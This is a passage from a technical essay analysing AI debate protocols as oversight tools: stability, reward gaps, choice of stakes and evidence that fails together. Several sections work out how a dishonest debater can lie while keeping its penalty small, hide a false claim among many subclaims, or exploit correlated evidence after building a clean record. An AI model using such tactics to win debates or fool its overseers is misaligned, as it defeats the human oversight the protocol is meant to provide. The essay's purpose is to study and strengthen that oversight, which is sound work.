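The proof adds up what Bob's errors cost him. Suppose there are three splits. Let e₃ be the error in Bob's probability for the main claim, and let e₂, e₁ and e₀ be his errors on the subclaims that Alice picks, from top to bottom. At each split, an honest Alice picks the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong. Stability then limits how wrong his estimates for the subclaims can make the claim above them. At the first split, for example, they imply a probability that is at most ρe₂ away from the truth. Bob's earlier estimate was e₃ away, so the check pays Alice at least e₃ − ρe₂, multiplied by the stakes at that level. Her rewards are then at least:

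- (e₃ − ρe₂)/ρ³ at the first split
- (e₂ − ρe₁)/ρ² at the second
- (e₁ − ρe₀)/ρ at the third
- e₀ when the judge answers

Each error below the top appears once as a gain for Alice and once as a loss of the same size, so these errors cancel and the sum is exactly e₃/ρ³. The judge's term has to count as a loss for Bob, because otherwise e₀ would not cancel and he could avoid a penalty by postponing his error to the bottom level. The opening draw gives an honest Alice another (1 − e₃)/ρ⁴, so her total is at least 1/ρ⁴ whether or not Bob lies at the top.

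A smaller example shows the cancellation. Six of nine studies are favourable, ρ is 3, there is one split, and Bob gives the true claim a probability of only 0.4. He can be honest about the individual studies or lie about them to support his first estimate.

| Bob's error on each favourable study | Probability of a majority that this implies | Alice's reward at the split | Alice's reward from the judge | Sum |
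|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bob's penalty is 0.2 in every case, because the second check penalizes any lie he hides from the first by the same amount. The table assumes that he correlates his errors in the way that minimizes his penalty.

Soundness doesn't require stability. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is an estimator of limited size that holds her average reward to at most

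(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. An honest Alice therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who always lies earns at most η. The difference between them is the reward gap. If every split were as close as the corresponding row of the nine-study table, three splits would give a reward gap of about 1/10 for 9 of 9, 1/81 for 6 of 9 and 1/625 for 5 of 9, less η. For a claim that needs all nine, it would be 1/6,561.

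Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the inverse of the gap as the number of debates training needs to get a useful signal. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, that is 256 debates. This may be optimistic, because the judge's answer can move a single reward by nearly 1 in either direction. If that much noise is common, averaging it out takes on the order of the inverse gap squared, or about 65,000 debates.

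The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists and doesn't have to be much larger than Alice, but it gives no practical way to find one. It builds Bob with online gradient descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly corrects his estimates wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Every correction uses the right answers, which nobody has, so nobody can run the procedure. Actual training would have to arrive at a similar estimator by rewarding Bob for winning.

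### Choosing ρ in advance

The designers of a debate have to choose ρ before it starts, because ρ sets the stakes. The choice determines which cases are near-threshold. For a claim that v is above t, completeness holds if v is at least tρ/(ρ − 1). For the opposite claim, it holds if 1 − v is at least (1 − t)ρ/(ρ − 1). Shares between these limits have no guarantee. For a majority vote over many pieces, this gives:

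| Chosen ρ | Shares with no completeness guarantee | Reward gap with three splits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 1/81 |
| 4 | 33% to 67% | 1/256 |
| 10 | 44% to 56% | 1/10,000 |
| 51 | 49% to 51% | 1/6.8 million |

A ρ of 4 happens to exclude the same range, from 1/3 to 2/3, as the gap condition in doubly-efficient debate. That condition applies to the probability of the final verdict, which a long majority vote could push towards 0 or 1. In prover-estimator debate, the range applies to the share of favourable subclaims, and collecting more studies of the same kind doesn't change that share.

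If ρ is set too low, Bob can do better by lying about a true claim. Suppose the designers choose a ρ of 3, which is enough when six of nine subclaims are true, and there are three splits, but only five of nine subclaims are true at each split. If Bob honestly agreed that the main claim is true, Alice would gain 1/81 from the opening draw. Instead, he gives the main claim a probability of 0, gives each of the five true subclaims a probability of 0.8, and says that exactly one of the five is false. That would remove the majority, so his estimates are consistent with each other. He spreads his error in the same way over the parts of whichever subclaim Alice picks, so it shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25 and then to 1/125. The judge finally exposes an error of 1/125, for which Bob loses less than the 1/81 he would have lost by being honest.

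Alice would have done better to deny the true claim. Bob's probability of 0 would then have earned her the 1/81 from the opening draw, and she could still have collected the 1/125 at the end. With six true subclaims at each split, Bob would lose 1/27 by telling the same lie, so he would prefer to be honest. Whether a true answer is worth defending therefore depends on one vote at each split. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) makes the same point from Alice's side, saying that the choice of stakes implicitly forces her to make arguments of a certain stability.

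A high ρ protects more true claims but weakens the training signal on every question, including those with wide margins. The margin also matters more here than in sampling, where halving it quadruples the number of samples needed. In debate, halving a small margin doubles ρ, which divides the reward gap by about 16 when there are three splits and by about 128 when there are six.

The gap is this small partly because ρ is the same at every level. The cancellation in the proof would also work if the stakes rose by a different factor at each split. Suppose only the top vote is close, with a ρ of 51, and the two splits below it have a ρ of 4. The stakes could then rise by a total factor of 51 × 4 × 4 = 816, and the gap would be about 1/816 instead of 1/6.8 million. But the designers would have to know in advance which levels contain close votes, and they usually won't know this in a debate about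 an unfamiliar claim.

### How many parts fit into one step

The margin is also limited by the number of parts that Bob can handle at once. His estimates have to cover all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims. In the revised theorem, the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims, 10^18 for 20, and 2 × 10^90 for 100. The theorem therefore treats q as a small fixed number. Bob's computation also grows as 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the reward gap, so a gap of 1/256 adds a factor of at least 65,536.

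One step has too few parts to represent a fine margin. In a vote of nine, each vote is worth about 11 percentage points, so the narrowest possible majority is 5 of 9, or about 56%, which is well above 51%. Even the example with 200 of 300 favourable studies, which has a comfortable ρ of 4, would need a factor of 2^900 if Alice presented all the studies at once.

She could present nine studies chosen at random instead. If 200 of the 300 are favourable, a majority of the nine agrees with the full vote about 86% of the time. If 153 are favourable, it agrees about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A small sample is a reasonable substitute for the full vote only when the margin is wide.

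Alice could also divide the vote over several levels. If 80 of the first 150 studies and 73 of the second 150 are favourable, she can claim that the first half contains at least 79 and the second at least 72, which makes 151. Both subclaims have to be true, so ρ is 2, and with q equal to 2, Bob's factor is only 64. She can keep halving until each claim is about a single study, which takes nine splits. The reward gap is then 1/2^10, or 1/1,024. This argument works for the closest possible majority, but the judge could read all 300 studies with less effort than settling a thousand debates that each end with a question about one study.

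Bisection worked well in doubly-efficient debate because Bob could predict every verdict and always chose the half with the error. When nobody knows where the error is, halving the argument only spreads the search over more levels.

### From conditional to marginal errors

The idea of stability predates prover-estimator debate. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wanted large arguments to be robust, but they warned that honest ones often aren't. In their physics debates, two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

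They also gave a recipe for hiding a flaw. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because "if A, then F" is true by the rules of logic when A is false, and false when A is true. The debater can split both assertions again, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. Each split has a ρ of only 2, so no single step looks fragile. But over ten rounds these factors multiply to 1,024, and an opponent who has to search at random needs about that many attempts to find the false claim. A low ρ at each step therefore isn't enough if the argument is deep.

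The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate used a different definition of stability with two numbers, ε and ρ. If the error in each subclaim was at most ε, the resulting error in the claim had to be less than ρ × ε, with ρ below 1, so that errors shrank on the way up. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument where someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with 95%. The main theorem set ρ at 1/2. To outweigh any earlier losses, the stakes had to rise by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) at each level, which is 80 when ε is 10%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, already relied on the assumption that small variations in input probabilities don't matter much.

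The 2025 definition could require errors to shrink because it limited how they were correlated. It allowed each of Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his estimate for a subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, to be off by at most ε whatever those answers were. Bob couldn't say, for instance, that if one study was bad then all the others were too. For votes like those in the nine-study table, this makes independent errors the worst case. With ε at 1%, majorities of 9 of 9 and 6 of 9 are stable enough, because the error in the verdict is less than half a percent. A majority of 5 of 9 is not, and neither is a claim that needs all nine parts.

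Beth Barnes objected to this definition in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She pointed out that if the error in a claim has to be smaller than the largest error in its parts, the definition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument (one that needs every part to be true) or a proof that needs every step to be correct. This is a serious restriction, since much careful reasoning in mathematics, engineering and law takes that form.

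Conditional probabilities also caused trouble for the protocol itself, as the nine-part claim with one hidden false part shows. The 2025 protocol drew answers to the parts one after another, and the debate continued from Bob's estimate for the chosen part given the answers already drawn. Suppose the answer drawn for the first part is "false". Bob has said that exactly one part is false, so his estimate for every later part is now 1. Alice can pick the second part and say this estimate is too high. That part is actually false one time in nine, so she earns 1/9 on average from the judge while defending a false claim. Bob could prevent this by treating the parts as independent, but if nine independent parts each have an 8/9 chance of being true, the whole claim has a 35% chance of being true, which is also wrong.

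The July 2026 revision instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning Bob's overall estimate for each part, ignoring the others. In the example, this estimate stays at 8/9 whatever the draw, and Alice's profit disappears. But Bob can now correlate his errors, so the definition of stability has to allow for the worst correlation, which is why ρ can no longer be below 1. The revision compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ at each level, so that errors can grow as long as the punishment grows with them.

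The change partly answers Barnes's objection. Conjunctive arguments now qualify, but their reward gap is no larger than the chance of finding a single bad step by picking steps at random. For example, a proof with 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 if Alice presents all the steps at once. If she repeatedly halves it, ρ is 2 but there are ten splits, so errors can still grow by a total factor of 1,024. Barnes had also commented that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. The revised theorem fits that description well, since the gap depends on both ρ and the number of splits.

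An argument can be perfectly stable and still be useless to an honest debater. For example, a number is composite if at least one interval in the range of possible factors contains a factor. Only one interval has to qualify, so the claim has a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value. But if the number is the product of two very large primes, Alice doesn't know which interval contains a factor, so the argument fails the provability condition. She would have to defend the fast test for compositeness instead, and the proof that the test works is a conjunctive argument.

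Geoffrey Irving made a related point in his reply to Barnes, listing provability as a requirement alongside stability and compactness. He noted that without the provability requirement, one could extend a problem to a polynomial, much as the sumcheck protocol does, and the polynomial's values would always provide plenty of independent evidence for the answer. That evidence could make any argument stable, but debaters who can't work out the values couldn't use it.

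## Can more evidence create a margin?

More evidence can make each part of an argument more reliable, as long as the pieces of evidence don't share the same errors. But it can't move a value that is close to its threshold further away. If 51% of the studies on a drug are favourable, the figure is still 51% after someone reads every study perfectly.

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't overturn its conclusion. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on extra evidence to make arguments stable, a method that dates from the era of vacuum-tube computers.

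### Voting inside a machine

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann considered how to build a reliable computer from components that sometimes fail. One answer is to run three copies of the same calculation and feed the results into a "majority organ", which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and a second round of voting lowers it to 0.23%.

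The majority organ can fail too. If it fails more than one time in six, repeated voting makes the output no better than a coin toss. Even with good components, tripling everything at every step soon becomes impossible, because a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many components. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. He estimated that a machine with 2,500 tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors.

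Voting reduces errors in this way only if the errors are independent and the inputs would all agree if none were wrong. Suppose instead that the inputs should be yes, yes and no, and that each is still wrong 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong 17.2% of the time, so voting can add errors when the correct inputs are closely split.

The bundles also depend on a margin. Von Neumann counted a bundle as a yes if at least 93% of its wires were active, as a no if at most 7% were, and as a malfunction if the share was in between. To keep bundles near these extremes, he passed them through layers of components that strengthen whichever signal is more common. If nothing fails, twelve layers of majority organs raise the share of active wires in a huge bundle from 51% to 99.9%, or lower it from 49% to 0.1%. The result depends on which side of one half the bundle started on, and the layers don't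 enlarge that initial lead, so errors in slightly more than 1% of the wires before the first layer can reverse the result.

### Independent support for a claim

In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this idea to debate. Under Definition 8.1, a problem is s-supported if each basic question has s pieces of evidence that should all give the same answer, and each piece is very likely to be right whatever answers the others give. Definition 8.2 replaces the original question with one that uses majority votes over the evidence instead of single answers. The two questions must almost always have the same answer. They proved in Theorem 8.3 that, with enough support, the new question always has an argument that is stable in the 2025 sense.

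The July 2026 revision omits both definitions and the theorem. It still requires stability but leaves open which problems have stable arguments.

If n independent pieces of evidence are each wrong with probability e, the chance that a majority of them are wrong is at most (4e(1 − e))^(n/2). This is the Chernoff bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. When each piece is wrong 20% of the time, the bound is 0.8^n.

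| Independent pieces, each wrong 20% of the time | Chernoff bound on a wrong majority | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5.8% |
| 25 | 0.38% | 0.037% |
| 101 | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 120 billion |

The proof of Theorem 8.3 needs much better evidence than this. Each piece must be right with probability above 1 − ε/(4n), where n is now the length of the question in bits and ε is the largest error Bob, the estimator, may make about each piece. For a question of 1,000 bits and an ε of 10%, each piece must be wrong less than once in 40,000 times. The votes therefore mainly absorb Bob's errors rather than the judge's.

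The amount of evidence needed also multiplies with the argument's depth, because every copy of a subclaim needs fresh evidence. If each vote has 25 inputs and the argument has three levels of voting, each basic question needs 25³, or 15,625, pieces of evidence.

### Evidence that fails together

A judge can't find out whether pieces of evidence are independent by asking about them. If 25 pieces all support a claim, they may be separate confirmations or may all repeat the same mistake, and asking about each piece again would return the same answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and wrote that independence has to be established in some other way.

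A shared flaw in the evidence matters more than a failure of stability, which makes an honest prover lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one. Under the voting method, the debaters argue about the result of a majority vote instead of the original question. If the evidence shares a flaw, the vote may give the wrong answer, and even a sound debate about the vote will then reward the debater who defends that answer. The 2025 paper therefore warned that safety would depend on knowing that the evidence was independent.

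*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unrefereed forum post from August 2026, works out how bad the problem can be. Its main example is a shared blind spot, where every piece of evidence relies on the same source and that source is wrong 20% of the time. Each piece is then wrong 20% of the time, as in the table, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the pieces are all wrong at the same time, so the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, however many pieces there are.

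Much weaker links are also harmful. By the formula given earlier for correlated readings, 101 pieces with a pairwise correlation c of 0.01 are worth only about 50 independent ones, and no number of pieces with that correlation is worth more than 100. The formula describes only how much the average varies, so it would be a mistake to put 100 into the Chernoff bound and conclude that the majority would almost never be wrong. The formula doesn't rule out a rare event in which half the pieces fail at once.

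The post instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount when only its average and variance are known. For a large number of pieces, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

c·e(1 − e) / [c·e(1 − e) + (1/2 − e)²].

With e at 20% and c at 0.01, this is 1.7%. A majority can be wrong that often if, for example, slightly more than half of the pieces are wrong together on 1.7% of questions, and the pieces are wrong 19.5% of the time on the rest.

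The inequality is correct, but the post wrongly calls the shared blind spot the worst possible case. A vote fails as soon as slightly more than half the pieces fail, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by making the rest fail too. If a different half fails each time, the majority can be wrong 40% of the time even though each piece is wrong only 20% of the time. At that error rate (e = 20%), the formula gives an impossible 64% under perfect correlation, and it gives the true worst case only if the correlation c is at most 0.375.

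As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and ignoring any vote whose ceiling is too high. In the example, the ceiling falls below 1% only if the correlation is below about 0.006. An auditor who could compare two pieces of evidence on each past question would need more than 100,000 questions with known answers to detect a correlation that small. The post also points out that a patient debater could build a clean record first, and that the debater, not the auditor, chooses which pieces of evidence to link.

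Some links are unavoidable. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says in its research agenda that most real computations have at least one unstable step. For instance, debaters may have to spell out a question before presenting evidence on it, and a mistake at that stage can ruin everything that follows. If they adopt a bad definition of "favourable", they may misclassify many of the 300 drug studies in the same direction, however carefully they read each one. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows how to handle such steps. AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

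The revised definition of stability already allows for the worst correlation, and under that definition voting makes an argument less stable. Suppose a claim needs all nine of its parts, so its ρ starts at 9. Alice, the prover, backs each part with 25 pieces of evidence, all truly favourable, and takes a majority. Bob can pick one part at random and reverse 13 of its 25 pieces. This always overturns the claim, but each piece is wrong only 1/9 × 13/25, or 5.8%, of the time. The new ρ is the inverse of that, about 17, so the extra evidence has nearly doubled ρ, for the same reason that a 20% error rate in each piece could become a 40% error rate in the majority.

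### Reading a close vote accurately

Even when errors are independent, more accurate readings do not widen the margin. Suppose the question is whether more than half of 300 studies are favourable, and each reader misjudges a study 20% of the time. The debaters could use one reader per study or take the majority verdict of 25 readers on each.

| Favourable studies | Readers per study | Chance of the right verdict | Lies needed to remove the majority | ρ |
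|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 99.999% | 50 | 4 |
| 200 | 25 | Almost 100% | 50 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 57% | 3 | 51 |
| 153 | 25 | 99.997% | 3 | 51 |

With 153 favourable studies, an honest count based on one reader per study does little better than a coin toss, while one based on 25 readers per study almost always gets the verdict right. The same effect occurs in the proof systems that need no margin, where the judge's answers are reliable enough for an exact count. But a dishonest debater still needs only three lies, and the opponent still has to find them. When the margin is wide, a single noisy reading of each study is enough, and the other 7,200 readings add almost nothing.

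Theorem 8.3 could cover the close vote only if there were independent evidence for every entry in the record of the computation. Its proof treats a computation as a series of steps and protects every step with votes. For a count, the record includes the running totals as well as the verdicts on single studies. It is hard to see what independent evidence, other than the 300 verdicts themselves, could show that exactly 153 of the 300 studies are favourable.

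51% can also describe how reliable the evidence is, and then more evidence does help. A recollection published by Web of Stories describes an early project, with von Neumann as a consultant, to build a reliable computer from units that worked correctly only slightly more than half the time. Similarly, suppose a drug either works or doesn't, and each study independently reaches the right conclusion 51% of the time. The majority of 10,000 such studies would be right about 98% of the time. The studies are noisy measurements of one fact, and that fact isn't close to any threshold. But if the question is whether most studies are favourable, 51% is the quantity in dispute.

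Evidence this weak is also very sensitive to shared errors. If each piece is wrong 49% of the time and errors have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, then by Cantelli's inequality the majority of a very large number of pieces could be wrong up to 96% of the time. At the same correlation, the upper bound is 1.7% when each piece is wrong 20% of the time.

Many of the quantities that people want debated, such as the quality of an essay, are matters of degree, with no underlying yes-or-no fact. Von Neumann considered a similar case, in which the share of active wires in a bundle represents a number between 0 and 1. He sketched a component with several stable levels, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It would move each signal to a neighbouring level, which would stop small errors from building up. But the component needs a threshold between each level and the next, so in this example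 it has ten thresholds instead of one. If they are halfway between levels, a signal of 0.549 becomes 0.5 and a signal of 0.551 becomes 0.6.

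## How often do values lie close to the threshold?

More evidence can't move a value away from its threshold, so the usefulness of debate depends partly on how many questions have values close to their thresholds. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 2% would lie within 0.01 of a threshold at one half. But people rarely choose questions or thresholds at random, and several ordinary ways of producing questions make close cases much more common.

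### The margin condition

Statisticians who study classification have a precise way to describe how common close cases are. A classifier uses measurements to predict a yes-or-no label, such as whether a patient has a disease. The best possible rule says yes whenever the probability of disease, given the measurements, is above one half, so the hardest patients to classify are those whose probability is close to one half. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, limited the number of such cases with a condition on the difference between two probability densities. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, stated it for the probability itself. For a value v and a threshold t, the margin condition is

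share of cases with |v − t| ≤ m is at most C × m^α.

The exponent α describes how quickly close cases become rare as m shrinks. Halving m halves the limit if α is 1 and quarters it if α is 2. The table gives an example of each, with the threshold at 0.5.

| α | Example | Within 0.1 of t | Within 0.01 | Within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% of values are almost exactly at t, the rest far away | 30% | 30% | 30% |
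| 1/2 | Values crowd towards t | 45% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 1 | Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | Values thin out towards t | 4% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| ∞ | No values between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The rows for 1/2 and 2 assume shares of √(2m) and 4m².)

An α of 0 places no restriction on the cases, because every collection of cases meets the condition with C = 1. An infinite α means there is a gap around the threshold that contains no cases, like the gap doubly-efficient debate requires between acceptance probabilities. Tsybakov calls an α of 1 a typical intermediate case. Suppose the chance that a drug helps depends on the dose, and patients receive evenly spread doses. If the chance rises steadily through 50%, α is 1. If it levels off near 50% over a range of doses, many patients are close cases and α is below 1. If it jumps from 30% to 70% at some dose, there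 is a gap.

C also affects how many values lie close to the threshold, and it depends on where the threshold is. If exam marks follow a normal curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, 8% of candidates score within one mark of a pass mark of 60, but only 1.1% score within one mark of a pass mark of 40, even though α is 1 in both cases.

Close cases also take up a disproportionate share of the judge's time, because the number of judgements needed grows as 1/m². Suppose values are spread evenly and the judge gives up on any case with a margin below 0.01. The 2% of cases with margins between 0.01 and 0.02 then use 51% of all the judgements. Without a cut-off, the average number of judgements per case is guaranteed to be finite only if α is above 2.

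Mistakes near the threshold matter less in classification than in debate. If a patient's probability of disease is 0.51, predicting "no" is wrong 51% of the time and predicting "yes" is wrong 49% of the time, so the worse prediction raises the chance of error by only two percentage points. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, leave exact ties out of the condition because both predictions are then equally good. They show that misjudging every case within δ of the threshold adds at most 2C × δ^(1+α) to the error rate. With evenly spread values (α = 1) and δ = 0.01, that is 0.04 percentage points, although 2% of the cases get the wrong prediction. The usual guarantees for debate count all 2% as wrong verdicts, so assuming an α of 1 is less reassuring for debate than for classification.

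The condition also treats the collection of cases as given. In debate, the threshold often influences which cases arise.

### Recovering a number by repeated halving

Yes-or-no debates can recover a number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Whatever the number is, this leads to questions whose threshold is close to it. Suppose someone wants to know the probability that a judge says yes to two decimal places, and the true probability is 0.37.

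| Question | Correct answer | Margin | Judgements for 95% confidence (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is v above 0.5? | No | 0.13 | 89 |
| Above 0.25? | Yes | 0.12 | 105 |
| Above 0.375? | No | 0.005 | 60,000 |
| Above 0.3125? | Yes | 0.058 | 450 |
| Above 0.34375? | Yes | 0.026 | 2,200 |
| Above 0.359375? | Yes | 0.011 | 13,000 |
| Above 0.3671875? | Yes | 0.003 | 190,000 |

After seven questions, v must lie between 0.367 and 0.375. The midpoint is 0.371, which rounds to 0.37. Each threshold is the middle of the remaining range, so the margin of question k can't exceed 1/2^k, and the seventh margin is at most 0.008 for any v. An early question can also have a small margin by chance, as the third one does here. A gap in the distribution of values doesn't prevent small margins, because the procedure moves its thresholds towards the value.

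A mistake on a close question changes the estimate only slightly if the later answers are right. If the judge wrongly answered yes to the third question, the search would continue between 0.375 and 0.5, every later answer would be no, and the final estimate would be 0.379, which is too high by 0.009. A mistake on the first question would be much worse because the search could then never return an estimate below 0.5. But that question has a wide margin, so the judge is unlikely to get it wrong.

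### Proposals that only just pass

Someone who can improve a proposal but gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark will tend to stop soon after reaching it. Suppose a plan starts well below a pass mark of 0.5, and each revision raises its quality by a random amount between 0 and 0.04. If the planner stops at the first version that passes, every finished plan is less than 0.04 above the mark, and about 44% are within 0.01 of it. More gradual improvement produces closer cases. If each revision adds at most 0.02, about 75% of finished plans are within 0.01 of the mark. The margin condition still holds with α = 1, but C is 50 for the larger revisions and 100 for the smaller ones, compared with 2 for evenly spread values.

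Plans just above the threshold do deserve to pass, but when the planner relies on a noisy score, cases also cluster just below it. For example, if a plan's true quality is 0.48 and its score varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, it has a 16% chance of scoring above the threshold of 0.5. If the planner rewords the plan ten times without improving it, and gets a fresh score each time, the plan has an 82% chance of passing at least once. The debate then receives a plan whose true quality is slightly below the threshold but whose score is above it.

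Cases pile up at the threshold only because the planner has a reason to stop there. A planner who competes with others, or doesn't know where the threshold is, has a reason to keep going. The rules of a debate can also give planners a reason to go past the threshold. If an honest debater can be sure of winning only when two-thirds of the evidence is favourable, a planner who needs to win will aim for two-thirds, even though the claim is true at half. The rules can have this effect on plans and programs, which people can improve, but not on facts. For example, a debater can't honestly add favourable studies to the literature on a drug.

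### Comparing strong candidates

When a debate compares two options, the margin is the difference in their quality. People usually compare options that have already passed some selection, and these tend to be close in quality.

Suppose each candidate's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the final debate is between the best two. With two candidates, the gap between them averages 0.33 and is below 0.01 only 2% of the time. With ten candidates, the gap between the best two averages 0.09 and is below 0.01 10% of the time. With a hundred, it averages 0.01 and is below 0.01 63% of the time. A larger field produces a better winner on average, but the best two candidates are harder to tell apart.

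The effect is this strong because quality has a ceiling in the example, and good candidates cluster just below it. If quality follows a normal curve, which has no ceiling, the average gap between the best two falls only from 1.13 standard deviations with two candidates to 0.36 with a hundred. How common close finals are therefore depends on whether a few candidates can be far better than the rest. Such large differences are plausible for scientific ideas but less so for answers to a routine request.

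Close comparisons also arise without a contest. Developers often train a model on comparisons between its own answers to the same request, and these answers tend to be similar in quality because they come from the same model. The harder pairs in Landesberg's tests of GPT-5 also came from similar systems.

### Disputes that reach court

People may also dispute a question because it is close. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that legal cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each case has a position on a scale, such as how careless a driver was, and the plaintiff wins if that position is past a fixed legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the case's position with some error.

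Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, use an example to show that this favours close cases because the same difference of opinion about the facts matters much more near the standard. Suppose the two sides' estimates differ by one standard deviation of that error. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly at the standard, the plaintiff expects a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts that chance at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations to the defendant's side of the standard, the two probabilities are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only about two points.

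The two sides go to trial if they disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the damages. If the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more in total than a settlement, they need to disagree by more than 20 percentage points. The cases that go to trial are therefore the close ones. As both sides become better at estimating where a case lies relative to the decision standard, fewer cases go to trial, and those that do lie closer to the standard. In the limit, about as many of these cases fall on one side of the standard as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half of them. The even split holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake.

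There is good evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones, but weaker evidence that they are closer to the decision threshold. Klerman and Lee report that in most studies, plaintiffs' success rates at trial differ from 50%. That doesn't refute the Priest and Klein model, which predicts 50% only in the limit and with equal stakes. Joel Waldfogel found rates close to 50% in kinds of cases that seldom went to trial, and much more variation where trials were common. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (2018), Chang and Hubbard tested the model on about half a million Taiwanese cases and found what they call suggestive, not conclusive, evidence that success rates approach 50% as settlement becomes more common.

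Even a rate of exactly 50% would not show that the cases were close, because a mixture of hopeless claims and certain winners could produce the same figure. Chang and Hubbard cite more direct evidence from Siegelman and Donohue that the strongest and weakest employment discrimination claims were more likely to settle. Other studies suggest a different pattern. According to Klerman and Lee, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims in which the doctor had made an error went to trial 10% of the time, and the others 23% of the time. A doctor who knows there was no error has good reason to refuse a settlement, so trials may include many weak claims as well as close ones. A study of New York cases found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

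The model carries over to AI debate only in part. When a developer assigns two debaters to opposite sides, they will argue however clear the case is, so no case settles. If the second debater can choose whether to object, two copies of the same AI model would probably make similar estimates and disagree less often than litigants do. Selection is more likely to happen earlier, when people decide which questions need a debate, because they can answer obvious questions with less effort. If 2% of questions are close, and people are ten times as likely to send a close question to debate as any other, close questions make up 17% of the debates.

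### Exact questions and fuzzy questions

In their July 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the optimistic possibility that all the questions that matter fall into two classes. Some depend very precisely on each of their parts, as a mathematical proof does. Others rest on a large amount of noisy evidence, as most scientific knowledge does, and a few errors make little difference. If so, debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

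Code review illustrates how the second class might work. A reviewer may be unable to find the bugs in a large program but can often guess where they are and ask for tests there. If the programmer supplies enough tests, the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. Similarly, a debater needs only one stable argument for a conclusion. Training should favour that argument, because the debater would lose on average with unstable ones. A close vote in one argument is therefore a problem only if no stable argument is available.

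But some questions depend precisely on fuzzy judgements. One is whether 153 of 300 studies are favourable. Lean can verify that 153 is more than half of 300, but not that a particular study is sound, which is a fuzzy judgement. Another is whether a contract is acceptable when a single unacceptable passage would make it fail. The division into two classes would work only if such questions were rare, and the processes that produce close cases suggest they may not be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the division holds.

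A participant in the forum discussion of the 2025 version of the protocol raised a different doubt about whether questions of research advice have independent evidence at all. The participant suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't, so a dishonest debater can present a different correct proof of X. Checking both proofs in Lean would not help, because both would pass. The honest debater has to argue that one proof is more natural for a textbook, which is a matter of mathematical taste. It is unclear what would count as several independent pieces of evidence for that.

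The textbook question would make a good test because it has a definite answer that researchers can look up. Requests for real research advice often have no such answer. A team that asks which experiment to run next has probably already dropped the poor ideas, so the debate would compare strong candidates. The arguments for each may also rest on the same few intuitions about what is likely to work.

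## What is still guaranteed when there is no margin?

A close case falls outside the guarantees of both doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate. In doubly-efficient debate, either side may then win. In prover-estimator debate, a false claim still earns almost nothing on average, but a true claim may also earn nothing. Whether that is safe depends on what people do when a debate fails to establish a claim.

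### Either side may win inside the gap

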